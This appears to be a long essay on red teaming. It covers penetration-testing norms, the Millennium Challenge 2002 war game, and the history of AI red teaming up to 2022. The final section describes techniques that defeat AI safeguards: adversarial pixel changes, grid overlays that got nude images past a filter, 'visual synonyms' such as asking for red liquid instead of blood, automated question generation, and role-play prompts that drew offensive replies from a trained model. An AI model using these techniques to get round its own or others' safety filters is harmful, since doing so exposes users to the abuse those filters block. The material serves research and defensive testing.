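At least one *trusted contact* must be able to stop a covert test. Otherwise, defenders might shut down an important service or call the police over a harmless exercise. The contact also has to distinguish the test from real attacks. The NSA's red team found intruders with French internet addresses inside the military networks, and defenders who knew about the exercise might easily have mistaken them for part of it. Contacts should be reachable during the test and have read the contract. In Iowa, the letter named contacts, but one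 didn't answer and another disputed the scope.

Secrecy can cause trouble even when the contact does the job well. During Eligible Receiver, the NSA lawyer who had to approve each step kept odd hours and used his encrypted phone more than usual, so the agency's security staff began investigating him for espionage. A senior official told one security officer the truth and had him keep pretending to investigate until the exercise ended.

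After the test, the testers write a *report with severity ratings* that describes each flaw, gives evidence and recommends a repair. The report ranks the flaws because an owner with 200 findings can't fix them all at once and might otherwise start with the easiest. Many testers use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easy it is to exploit and how much harm it could do. These scores need some judgement. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. The US government's vulnerability database rated it only 5.0 under the version of the system then in use.

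Evidence also makes a report harder to argue with. The head of the NSA's red team brought photographs of password lists found in rubbish bins and recordings of officers reading their passwords to strangers over the phone. He had planned to mention that the team had cracked the password of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but Minihan cut the line to avoid annoying the chairman.

The last step is to *repair and retest*. By early July 1997 the NSA had given 80 per cent of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency that ran the military's networks, according to slides in the National Security Archive's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*. The Joint Staff planned to test the recommended fixes in later exercises. A retest can show that the repairs were not enough, as the second tiger team's attack on a repaired system did in the 1970s. Radack also advises owners to look for the root cause. For example, a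 rule that rejects weak passwords protects more accounts than resetting a single password of "12345".

### Flaws found by outsiders

Many people who find flaws have no contract with the owner. For example, a student may notice that changing one digit in a web address brings up another customer's bill. If she tells nobody, the flaw remains, but if she publishes it immediately, criminals can use it before the company fixes it. Under the usual compromise, called *coordinated disclosure*, she reports the flaw privately to someone who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed time.

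The deadline exists because companies sometimes ignored private reports for months. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. A fixed deadline pressures slow companies, but if a company misses it, its customers may be exposed. Researchers therefore sometimes grant extensions, or publish early if criminals are already using the flaw.

A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for valid reports of security flaws. This gives them a reason to report a flaw rather than ignore it or sell it to criminals, and gives the system's owner many more testers than it could employ. Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, offered one in 1995. In 2016 the Defense Department ran a bounty called Hack the Pentagon on some of its public websites. More than 1,400 people registered, and they found 138 flaws that qualified for payment. However, bounties rarely test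 whether defenders notice an attack, and participants tend to look for flaws that are easy to find and pay well.

Neither arrangement works well if finders fear a lawsuit. In the US, accessing a computer without authorisation is a crime, and a company could accuse even a helpful researcher of it. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and within stated rules. Companies usually include it in a public policy that lists which systems people may test and forbids them to copy customers' data or disrupt the service. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But a company can make promises only for itself, so if part of its website runs on another firm's computers, that firm may object, much as Dallas County did.

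### Shared names for flaws and methods

Two testers can report the same flaw under different names, and the owner may repair it twice or assume the repair is already done. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list has given each publicly known flaw its own number. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. MITRE, the research organisation where Bell and LaPadula worked, runs the list. Each record describes the flaw and identifies the affected products and versions, so an administrator can check whether a machine needs the repair.

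Much of what the NSA team exploited in 1997 would not get a CVE number, because no manufacturer can fix mistakes such as an officer reading his password to a stranger. MITRE's other catalogue, ATT&CK, does cover such methods. It has been public since 2015 and describes what attackers do, based mainly on real intrusions. Its *tactics* are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or stealing data, and its *techniques* are ways to achieve them. The port's testers got in with the crane contractor's password. ATT&CK lists this technique as "Valid Accounts", along with groups that have used it and ways to detect it.

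A red team can plan an operation from these ATT&CK entries, and the defenders can record which steps they saw. If the defenders noticed the stolen password but missed the copying of files, they know they need to get better at detecting copying. But a company that detects every technique in ATT&CK could still miss a new one, because the catalogue can include only methods that somebody has described.

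### Tests led by threat intelligence

Banks combine most of these rules in one procedure. The Bank of England introduced CBEST in 2014 to test important British financial firms against the methods of attackers who might plausibly target them. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework for such tests across the European Union. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes threat-led penetration testing compulsory for some firms. Despite their name, these penetration tests are red team operations in the sense used here.

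Jones Day's *EU Standards for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2025) describes the accompanying regulation as the first harmonised set of rules for such tests across the EU's financial sector. The regulation covers everything from planning to repair.

1. **Preparation.** A small *control team* at the bank, which plays the part of the trusted contact, proposes the scope. The authority that supervises the test must approve it. Almost nobody else at the bank knows.
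2. **Threat intelligence.** A specialist firm studies who attacks banks like this one, and how. It writes scenarios for attacks on the bank's critical functions. Three go forward with the authority's approval, according to TRECCERT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Under DORA Is Now in Effect*. One might be a criminal group that tries to send fraudulent payments.
3. **The attack.** The red team attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it some help, such as an ordinary employee's account, so that the rest of the scenario still gets a test.
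4. **Reports and replay.** The red team reports within four weeks. The defenders write their own report, and the two sides go through the attack together, which testers call *purple teaming*. DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full* gives a ten-week window for this.
5. **Repair.** The bank plans how to fix what the test found, and the supervisors can follow its progress.

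The bank must do this at least every three years. According to *DORA*, a page by Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, the largest banks must hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own testers, but must hire outside ones for every third test.

Testing live systems is risky because a mistake could stop real payments, but a copy seldom has the same staff, forgotten accounts and hurried exceptions. Threat intelligence makes the attack realistic, but it can also leave the bank preparing for past attackers, as Fort Irwin trained soldiers to fight a Soviet regiment. TIBER-EU therefore allows an additional scenario based on attacks nobody has seen yet.

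### The norms in brief

| Norm | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Written authorisation and scope | Makes the attack lawful, provided the signer controls the target |
| Rules of engagement | Limit the damage that testers may do |
| Threat model | Ties the attack to plausible attackers |
| Trusted contact | Can stop the test and tell it apart from a real attack |
| Report with severity ratings | Lets the owner repair the worst flaws first |
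| Repair and retest | Checks that the repair works |
| Coordinated disclosure | Gives the owner time to repair a flaw before the public learns of it |
| Bug bounty | Pays outsiders to look for flaws and report them |
| Safe harbour | Protects outsiders who test in good faith |
| Shared catalogues | Give each known flaw or method one name |
| Supervised testing (finance) | Stops a firm from avoiding the test or choosing an easy one |

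## Why do some red teams change decisions while others are neutralised?

A European bank can't easily ignore its red team, because a supervisor approves the test and monitors the repairs. Most red teams work for the people they criticise and have no such backing. In July 2002 Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red side in the largest joint experiment the US armed forces had held. He sank much of the blue fleet on the fourth day, and two days later the organisers began giving orders to his forces themselves.

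### Millennium Challenge 2002

The experiment, Millennium Challenge 2002, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people, some in the field and some at computers. Congress ordered it, and the US Joint Forces Command, a young headquarters responsible for getting the services to fight together, ran it. The command wanted to assess *rapid decisive operations*, the idea that American forces with far better information could finish a war in weeks instead of months. An important part of this idea was the *operational net assessment*, a body of intelligence meant to predict how an enemy would react to each American move.

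Van Riper played a rogue general in a Persian Gulf scenario set in 2007. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, chose Van Riper because he thought him devious, and announced before the start that Red could win, according to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015). Van Riper had reason to doubt this. In the command's previous game, a year before the exercise, the white cell had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The command then told Congress that this earlier game had supported its ideas.

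Van Riper (2002) explains in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* that he struck first because Blue had moved its ships into the Gulf, rejected his offers to talk and given him until 27 July to meet eight demands. He knew the Americans could intercept radio and telephone calls, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields signalled to pilots with lights. On 26 July he rehearsed the attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft, and Blue did not react.

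The next day Red fired missiles from the shore, from merchant ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. Zenko counts 19 ships sunk, including the carrier, in five or ten minutes. Blue's analysts had reported on 15 July that the enemy seemed to be practising near-simultaneous missile strikes on a major ship, but Blue's staff did not anticipate the attack.

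### The restored fleet

The white cell ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that the controllers worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to continue.

Kernan did need a fleet, because troops in North Carolina and California were waiting to practise a landing and he had their transport aircraft for only 36 hours. At a press conference that September, transcribed in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he also argued that the simulation had put the fleet at an unfair disadvantage. Real ships had to keep to permitted lanes near the coast, and the computers moved the simulated ships to the same positions, within sight of Red's launchers. The Navy would normally have stayed beyond the horizon. The operators had also switched off some of the ships' simulated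 defences because these had started firing at civilian aircraft and merchant ships.

These are serious objections, and nobody has fully answered them. One fault in the model stopped certain Blue missiles from shooting down missiles that Red launched from the air. A retired naval officer who assessed the losses corrected for this by removing every hit by an air-launched missile, which saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. But he did not correct for the fleet's position near the shore, so it is unclear how many ships would have survived under fairer conditions.

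### The limits on Red

Umpires often return sunk ships to play, as the Japanese did in their war games before Midway. Other limits on Red are harder to defend. For 17 days before the start, Blue's forces sailed and flew into the region while Red was forbidden to lay mines or attack them. Red could not begin an offensive between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. because Blue had too few staff for a night shift. A 29 July rule then allowed Blue, but not Red, to start fighting on land at night.

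That day the exercise director also began sending orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper reproduces messages that list which of Red's air-defence radars should be on, so that Blue could find and bomb them. If that failed, the controllers planned to turn the radars off. Zenko adds that the white cell forbade Red to fire on Blue's troop transports. Van Riper asked to use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland, but the director said this would not suit the character he was playing. According to Van Riper, the character's written profile clearly included it. Van Riper stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser.

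The controllers then scripted much of the exercise themselves. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers had the defenders of two surrender. Blue's sensors couldn't find the red general in the simulation, so from 5 August the controllers supplied his location every day until a Blue raid killed him, as planned, on the 9th. The white cell also gave the Blue commander's staff the intelligence for another proposed raid, and the planners connected that raid to the operational net assessment's database only afterwards, yet the commander cited it as evidence that the assessment worked. This may be the most damaging detail in Van Riper's account, because the assessment was one of the main things the experiment was supposed to test.

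Van Riper wasn't neutral, since he had thought the U.S. Joint Forces Command's ideas dangerous before the game began. But he graded each restriction by its effect on the results and called several minor, which would be surprising if he only wanted to discredit the exercise. The command's own 752-page final report supports his main charge. Zenko quotes its admission that the organisers constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted". Yet in its summary, the command called the experiment the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date.

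### The case for constraints

Kernan thought Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. An exercise measures how well troops use methods they already have. An experiment tests a hypothesis, so certain events have to occur or there is nothing to measure. The command wanted to know, for example, how quickly a headquarters could plan a landing from the air. If Red had poisoned the landing area in a real war, the Americans would have waited or gone elsewhere, but Kernan's 36 hours left no time for either. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiments, had earlier commanded the National Training Center at Fort Irwin. He pointed out that even there the commander of the opposing force has to create the conditions a visiting unit needs for training.

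This is a good argument for restoring the ships. Organisers of an experiment about planning can assume that the fleet survives, but the results then can't show that it would have survived, or that rapid decisive operations would defeat such an enemy. The organisers could have recorded the sinking as evidence against their concept and then restored the fleet for the sake of the troops. In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Anderson and Dilegge (2015), who had both worked on red teams for the experiment, say that the white cell promised to note Red's successes in the analysis but did not. Cash said that his staff documented everything. But Anderson and Dilegge also say that the people who had developed the concepts oversaw the red, blue and white cells and the analysis, so no one independent could check.

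Afterwards the command's deputy commander claimed that the game had validated the concepts, and General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the money "well spent", as Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002) reported. Kernan was more careful, and by September said that only two of the four main concepts, not including the operational net assessment, were ready to go forward. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, the blue commander who lost his fleet, became an advocate of red teaming and by his own estimate set up at least 20 red teams in later posts. The attack therefore affected some participants much more than it affected the command's public claims.

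Van Riper gave his report to the command's leaders and heard nothing back. The report stayed secret until 2024, when the Pentagon released part of it in response to a 2013 request, according to The Spokesman-Review.

### Three decades of looking for submarines

By 2003 the Navy had spent about thirty years looking for ways to threaten its own missile submarines. Its analysts first studied how the Soviet Union might find them. In the mid-1980s they turned to evaluating intelligence findings, and later to terrorism and security in port. They also had to change their standard of safety. During the Cold War a fleet that could survive for hours was enough to deter a nuclear attack, but afterwards the Navy began to consider survival over days or months.

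The Defense Science Board credits the programme's long life largely to seven principles:

- a national purpose that everyone recognises
- stable and adequate funding
- highly competent people
- access to the details of the submarine programme
- independence to criticise
- direct accountability to a senior official who does not manage the submarines but can order changes
- a close relationship with the intelligence agencies, without being subordinate to them

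Van Riper also had money and capable people. But the officers who could change his orders were responsible for the success of the concepts he was attacking, and he had no other senior official to appeal to during the game.

Two other differences probably helped the submarine analysts. Part of the Navy had a reason to welcome their bad news, because a way to find an American submarine might also help the Navy's submarine hunters find a Soviet one. The analysts also worked on questions of physics and engineering. Zenko observes in *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners* that leaders will let a red team examine their operations but resist when it examines the ideas behind them, and that they would rather study a rival than themselves. Van Riper was attacking an idea, and Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had visited the command's headquarters to endorse the experiment.

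The submarine programme's long life does not by itself show that it changed decisions. In its account, the board does not name any change to a submarine that resulted from the programme, perhaps because such changes are secret. A red team can also last for decades because it seldom finds problems that are expensive to fix.

### Independence and interaction

The board thinks most of the difficulty comes from a trade-off between independence and interaction. A red team that works closely with the blue side learns enough to criticise it usefully, but may come to share its assumptions or hesitate to embarrass colleagues. A team that keeps its distance avoids these problems, but may misunderstand the plan or deliver its criticism too late.

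The American missile defence programme tried both arrangements. Some of its red teams worked out what countermeasures an enemy might build and had little contact with the engineers. The programme usually listed their results as threats to evaluate the system against, and these influenced the design less than threats reported by the intelligence agencies. Other red teams looked for weaknesses in the system itself, so they had to exchange detailed information with the engineers constantly. The board found that this was hard to keep up despite good intentions. It also could not tell whether the young officers who built working countermeasures from commercial parts had much effect on the programme.

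Zenko's book *Red Team* recommends six practices, although he reports that red teamers dislike the term "best practice". James King lists and explains them in his review of the book for the *Small Wars Journal*. Several of the practices correspond closely to the causes of failure that the board identified.

| Cause of failure (the board) | How it happens | Related practice (Zenko) |
|---|---|---|
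| No clear task | The sponsor never states an objective, and the team doesn't take the work seriously | None |
| Capture | The team tries to guess what its sponsor wants to hear | Be outside and objective |
| Marginalisation | The team is too far from the people who decide | The boss must buy in; be willing to hear bad news and act on it |
| Poor contact with Blue | The team looks like one more critic on the sidelines | Be inside and aware |
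| Leaks | Decision makers stop trusting the team | Choose fearless sceptics with finesse |

Zenko also advises red teams to have "a big bag of tricks", so that they can fit the method to the problem. He says they should challenge an organisation just enough, because constant challenge would stop it from getting anything done. The board similarly warns that heavy criticism can make people abandon a new idea before they have developed it properly, but it also says that leaders often call in a red team after they have spent too much to change course.

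In *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming* (2025), Zenko argues that the most effective challenges are "early and rare". That suits one-time company decisions, such as a merger or a new strategy, but it would have been poor advice for the Navy, because foreign methods of detecting submarines kept changing.

The two lists differ most on which factor matters most. King thinks it is probably the boss's support. The board says it may be the culture of the whole organisation, and that the organisations most in need of red teams often have a culture hostile to them. Millennium Challenge suggests that a boss's early support is a poor guide to whether that support will last. Kernan picked Van Riper himself and promised that Red could win, but his support gave way once Red's success threatened the landing.

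### More red teams, heard and unheard

The commission on missile threats that Rumsfeld chaired in 1998 was better protected than Van Riper because Congress had created it by law, so the intelligence agencies could not easily suppress its findings. Its nine members included Richard Garwin, a physicist and well-known critic of missile defence, which made it harder to dismiss as one-sided than Team B. In 1995 the agencies had estimated that no new country could threaten the mainland United States with long-range missiles for 15 years. The commission unanimously concluded that North Korea or Iran could do so within about five years of deciding to. According to the board, the commission perhaps had more effect than any other outside red team on how the missile defence programme was run.

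The commission was also lucky with its timing, because North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan about six weeks after the report came out. The commission's influence doesn't prove that it was right. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, and Iran had not tested one two decades after the report. The delay doesn't refute the commission, which had described what those countries could do rather than what they would do, but it makes the warning look less urgent than it did in 1998.

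The US Federal Aviation Administration's red team had much less backing. The agency formed it after the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, and its members tried to smuggle weapons and mock bombs through airport security. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the national commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 that the team usually succeeded. He said managers had ordered the team not to write up some findings or retest the worst airports, and had begun to warn airports of its visits. An official investigation of his complaint found that the agency had badly mismanaged the programme, but did not confirm a deliberate cover-up.

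If his account is right, the team was marginalised as thoroughly as a red team can be. But heeding it might not have stopped the hijackings. The rules in 2001 allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, so the hijackers could have taken such knives through a checkpoint even if the guards had applied the rules perfectly. A red team could have exposed that problem only if it had permission to question the rules as well as how well guards applied them.

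In 2003 the board recommended that military colleges teach red teaming, and in 2004 the Army tried to solve the staffing problem by opening a school for it, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas. Its graduates joined commanders' staffs, where they were supposed to question plans, but the school couldn't make commanders want to hear the questions. King mentions a red team in Afghanistan that had a bad experience with General Stanley McChrystal, an example Zenko uses to warn about commanders' support. (Zenko is now a partner in McChrystal's consulting firm, where he sells red teaming to companies.) The Army closed the school in the early 2020s, but the closure alone is little evidence of how well it taught, since armies also close good schools to save money.

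Red teams in computer security have lost funding as well. In early 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American civilian networks, ended contracts for some of its red-team workers. One of them said more than 100 had lost their jobs, while the agency said its red team was still operating.

An Israeli case is the hardest to explain with either list. The Israeli press reported that the devil's advocate office in military intelligence warned more than once in the weeks before October 2023 that Hamas might attack. On paper, the office had most of what the board and Zenko ask for, including a direct line to decision makers. If the reports are accurate, its warnings reached the right people but did not change the prevailing view. One possible reason, suggested by the experiments on dissent, is that people dismiss an assigned critic more easily than a sincere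 one.

### Rules drawn from known outcomes

All these cases became well known because people already knew how they ended. The board, for example, counts President Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis as successful red teaming, partly because he sent two advisers into another room to draft a different reply to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. If the crisis had ended in war, few people would remember those drafts as good red teaming. The board also lists the Japanese war games before Pearl Harbor as a failure, although it accepts that the attack sank or disabled most of the American battleships, as intended. It argues that a thorough red team might have suggested bombing the docks and oil tanks instead.

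Writers on Millennium Challenge do something similar. The National Security Archive (2024) quotes Nate Jones, who requested Van Riper's report, as saying that the experiment foreshadowed the challenges of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But Iraq did not sink any American warships in 2003. Most of the trouble came later, from insurgents on land, who had little in common with Van Riper's forces except cheap weapons.

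The cases also leave out red teams that an organisation ignored without suffering for it. Books seldom cover a general who overruled his red team and then won, so nobody knows how often ignoring one leads to disaster. And a condition such as "the boss must buy in" will fit almost any case in hindsight, because people tend to judge a boss's support by whether he eventually accepted the findings.

Some of the rules can be justified without counting cases. If Blue's sponsors can tell Red where to put its radars, Red's defeat isn't evidence that Blue's plan works, and a finding can't change a decision if it never reaches anyone with the power to act on it. Advice about how often to use a red team, or what sort of person should join one, is much less certain. To test it, a researcher could rate several dozen red teams on the board's conditions when they start work and later count how many of their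 findings led to a change. The Air Force's red team judged itself in a similar way, by whether its data altered a development plan or a purchase, but a change for the worse also counts as a success by that measure.

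## How did AI developers begin red teaming, up to 2022?

AI researchers attacked their own systems for several years before any company gave the job to a red team. Their first methods came from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a probability to each possible label for a picture. In late 2013 a group led by Christian Szegedy at Google reported that it could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an input an *adversarial example*.

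A year later Szegedy's colleague Ian Goodfellow and others published a quick method of altering pictures to fool a classifier. The attacker, who needs access to the classifier's parameters, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the classifier's error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. If x is the original picture, J the error and ε the size of the change, the altered picture is x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ). The effects of these small changes add up because a picture has many thousands of pixels. In the best-known example, a classifier labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence, and the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent. The group also trained a classifier on altered pictures with the correct labels, which made it harder to fool in the same way.

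This method doesn't transfer easily to text. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a small change to a sentence can greatly change its meaning. Automatic searches for harmful inputs also tended to produce gibberish that no ordinary user would type, whereas researchers needed attacks in plain language to test a chatbot.

In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users soon got it to post racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company took Tay offline within a day. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

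### The first company red teams

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that AI researchers borrow more deliberately from computer security. The report grew out of a February 2017 workshop at Oxford of experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. It mostly covered how criminals and governments might use AI to attack people, for instance with imitated voices or automated hacking, but it also warned that attackers could exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves. Red teaming came first in its list of security practices to explore, ahead of formal verification and the private disclosure of flaws.

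Microsoft formed an AI red team the same year. It grew out of the company's existing security testing and at first looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool classifiers. Facebook formed one soon after. Users of Instagram, its photo-sharing service, had been getting nude pictures past an automatic filter by laying grids or dots over them, a crude version of the invisible changes Szegedy's group had made. Both companies used "red team" much as people in computer security did, to mean specialists who attack their employer's systems.

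*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defined a red team exercise as an organised attempt to find weaknesses in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by a dedicated team that thinks and works like an attacker. The report recommended that AI developers run such exercises and share their best practices and tools. It also suggested trying bounties for people who found bias or safety problems, modelled on bug bounties.

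"Toward Trustworthy AI Development", a 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, mainly addressed how an AI company could prove its claims to outsiders. Many companies had published ethical principles, but nobody outside could check whether they followed them. The report noted that airline passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technology behind airline safety, not because of the manufacturer's publicity. It proposed red teaming as a way for developers to show that they had paid attention to how people might misuse their systems. Most earlier red teams had reported only to their sponsors, so providing evidence to outsiders was a second purpose, added to finding flaws. The two purposes can conflict, because a company that expects to publish the results has a reason to hope for mild ones.

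### Build it, break it, fix it

By then Dinan and colleagues at Facebook had borrowed a method from a secure programming contest. Some teams in the contest built programs, others tried to break them, and the builders then fixed the flaws. The researchers replaced the programs with a classifier that labels messages as safe or offensive, and the expert breakers with *crowdworkers*, people who do short paid tasks over the internet.

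The researchers built the first classifier from more than 100,000 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points in a round, one for each success, with two tries per point. To keep the standard simple, the researchers asked whether a message would be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone the writer had just met online. Once they had 1,000 successful attacks, they retrained the classifier on them and started again.

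Workers scored an average of 4.56 points out of five in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. They also changed how they wrote. When the researchers asked for offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 18 per cent contained profanity, but in the third round of attacks only about 1 per cent did. Workers used negation and figures of speech instead, such as "snakes hiding in the grass".

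The improvement was partly specific to single messages. When workers could see part of a conversation and continue it, their average score rose again, to 2.89. When one person said he loved to read, for example, a worker replied "reading the menu doesnt count", which is an insult only in context. Retraining also made a larger share of the classifier's flags wrong. On the Wikipedia comments, about 85 per cent of the messages flagged by the first classifier were offensive, compared with 71 per cent for the final version, which the researchers trained after the third round. Workers may therefore have found the later versions harder to beat partly because they flagged more messages of all kinds.

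### Crowdworkers against a chatbot

The next Facebook project tested chatbots themselves rather than the filter. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers hold 14-turn conversations with several bots and try to goad them into unsafe replies. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe and, for unsafe ones, guessed how much of the population would agree: almost nobody, less than 10 per cent, less than half or more than half. Three other people then checked the labels.

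The project collected 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. The annotators considered about 40 per cent of the messages offensive, and a third of those, or roughly 10,500, came from the bots. The rest came from the workers, who often tried insults first. Existing filters caught the insults easily, so the researchers changed the instructions and suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics. Workers then wrote fewer unsafe messages and drew more from the bots. They also improved with practice, both from one task to the next and within a conversation as they learned a particular bot's weaknesses.

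Xu and colleagues trained a new filter partly on these conversations. If it flagged a message from either side, the bot changed the subject to a harmless topic chosen at random. They then tested the system on 180 conversations kept out of the training data, and three people judged each reply. Facebook's main chatbot gave acceptable replies 55 per cent of the time without a filter, 78.2 per cent with a filter from the 2019 project, and 94.4 per cent with the new one.

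These test conversations were fixed in advance, so nobody could look for a way round the new filter. An attacker who could try again after each failure would probably have done better than one success in 18.

### One model attacks another

Crowdworkers are expensive and can write only a limited number of messages, so Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the attack in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model made by the AI company DeepMind. They also used Gopher as the attacker, with a different prompt (the text that a model continues).

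The attacking model received the words "List of questions to ask someone:" and the number 1, and continued the list. The chatbot answered each question, and a smaller classifier estimated the probability that the answer was offensive. The researchers had trained this classifier on the Facebook conversations, so its estimates still depended on the crowdworkers' judgement. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7 per cent.

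To find failures more often, the researchers used *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model so that its outputs score higher. If the classifier gave a reply the probability r of being offensive, the question that prompted it scored −log(1 − r). That score was about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.99, so the attacking model could gain most from questions whose replies the classifier rated as almost certainly offensive.

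A model trained in this way tends to settle on one trick that works, so the researchers added a penalty for departing from its original way of writing. With a weak penalty, more than 40 per cent of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78 per cent of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of these asked in some form what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. A high success rate can therefore mean that a red team has found one flaw thousands of times. With a slightly stronger penalty, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as those that people had written for Facebook.

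Testing on this scale revealed problems that the crowdworkers had missed. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the Facebook conversations. Some failures also suggested a cause. The chatbot repeatedly told a joke about dyslexic people, and the researchers found it 546 times in the training text, where a developer could delete it. The researchers also had the attacking model write 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 of the chatbot's answers contained one. Some were helpline numbers, which the chatbot often gave in the wrong context, and a few were private numbers.

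But the method finds only what the classifier can recognise. Perez and colleagues noted that a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation. They also warned that outsiders could use the same technique against commercial chatbots, and that an attacker needs only one success while the developer has to defend against every attempt. The developer has some advantages, such as access to the training data and the chance to test first.

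### Outside experts for DALL·E 2

Before announcing DALL·E 2, a model that produces pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022, OpenAI had outside experts in subjects such as bias and disinformation test it. The company called their work red teaming and cited the 2020 report's definition.

According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), the harms in the DALL·E 2 exercise included biased representation, harassment, misinformation, and copyright and trademark problems. OpenAI also described "visual synonyms". For example, a filter might block a request for a picture of blood, but a user could ask for a pool of red liquid.

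Experts can recognise harms that a crowdworker might overlook. A disinformation specialist, for example, is more likely to know which sort of fake photograph a propagandist would find useful. However, a small group of experts can't easily produce the thousands of examples that engineers need to train a filter or compare two versions of a model.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, wanted to make such comparisons. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to "make the AI behave badly" in open conversation. Workers chose their own topics and typically sent one to four messages per attempt. After each message, they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave them twice as many chances to catch a bad reply, and gave Anthropic pairs of replies labeled to show which was worse.

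The workers attacked models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions, and the workers didn't know which one they were talking to.

| Version | How it produced replies | Attacks on the 2.7, 13 and 52 billion sizes | Harmlessness score as size increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Continued from one example conversation | 1,151; 2,587; 1,414 | No clear trend |
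| Prompted | Continued from 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | 2,044; 2,174; 17,739 | No clear trend |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies and kept the two that scored as least harmful | 1,445; 1,263; 1,273 | No clear trend |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Learned to write replies that earned high scores | 2,498; 2,292; 3,081 | Rose, and matched rejection sampling at the largest size |

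Anthropic measured harm in two ways. At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (a failure) to 4 (a great success). A scoring model trained on the workers' choices between pairs of replies also rated how harmless each reply was, and the researchers used the score of the least harmless reply in the conversation.

Workers succeeded about 35 per cent of the time, by their own ratings. The rejection sampling version was the hardest to attack, but often because it gave evasive answers. The 14 examples of good behaviour made no clear difference. This surprised the researchers, because the same prompt had reduced toxic replies in earlier tests. They thought those tests might have been less hostile than a person trying to cause trouble.

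The study is best known for finding that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. This trend appeared only in the automatic score, which those models had been trained to raise. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. Those ratings were noisy enough to hide a real improvement, so the finding could still be right, but it is less certain than it appears in the study's summary.

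To check how consistent the ratings were, Anthropic had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations again. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. People often disagreed about whether an attack had worked, which had seldom been in doubt when a tiger team in the 1970s tried to read a forbidden file.

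The number of attacks also overstates their variety. About 50 workers made 80 per cent of them. Workers on the main platform earned a fixed amount for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused a template that asked for an insult about a different group each time. Nobody asked for malicious computer code, although the model's training data had included code. When workers asked how to build a bomb, Anthropic didn't know whether they could tell working instructions from faulty ones.

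A few of Anthropic's own staff also tried some informal attacks. They found that they could get the model trained with human feedback, which they knew well, to produce offensive replies by asking it to play a malevolent character. No such role-play attack appears in the data the company released, which came from hundreds of people less familiar with the model.

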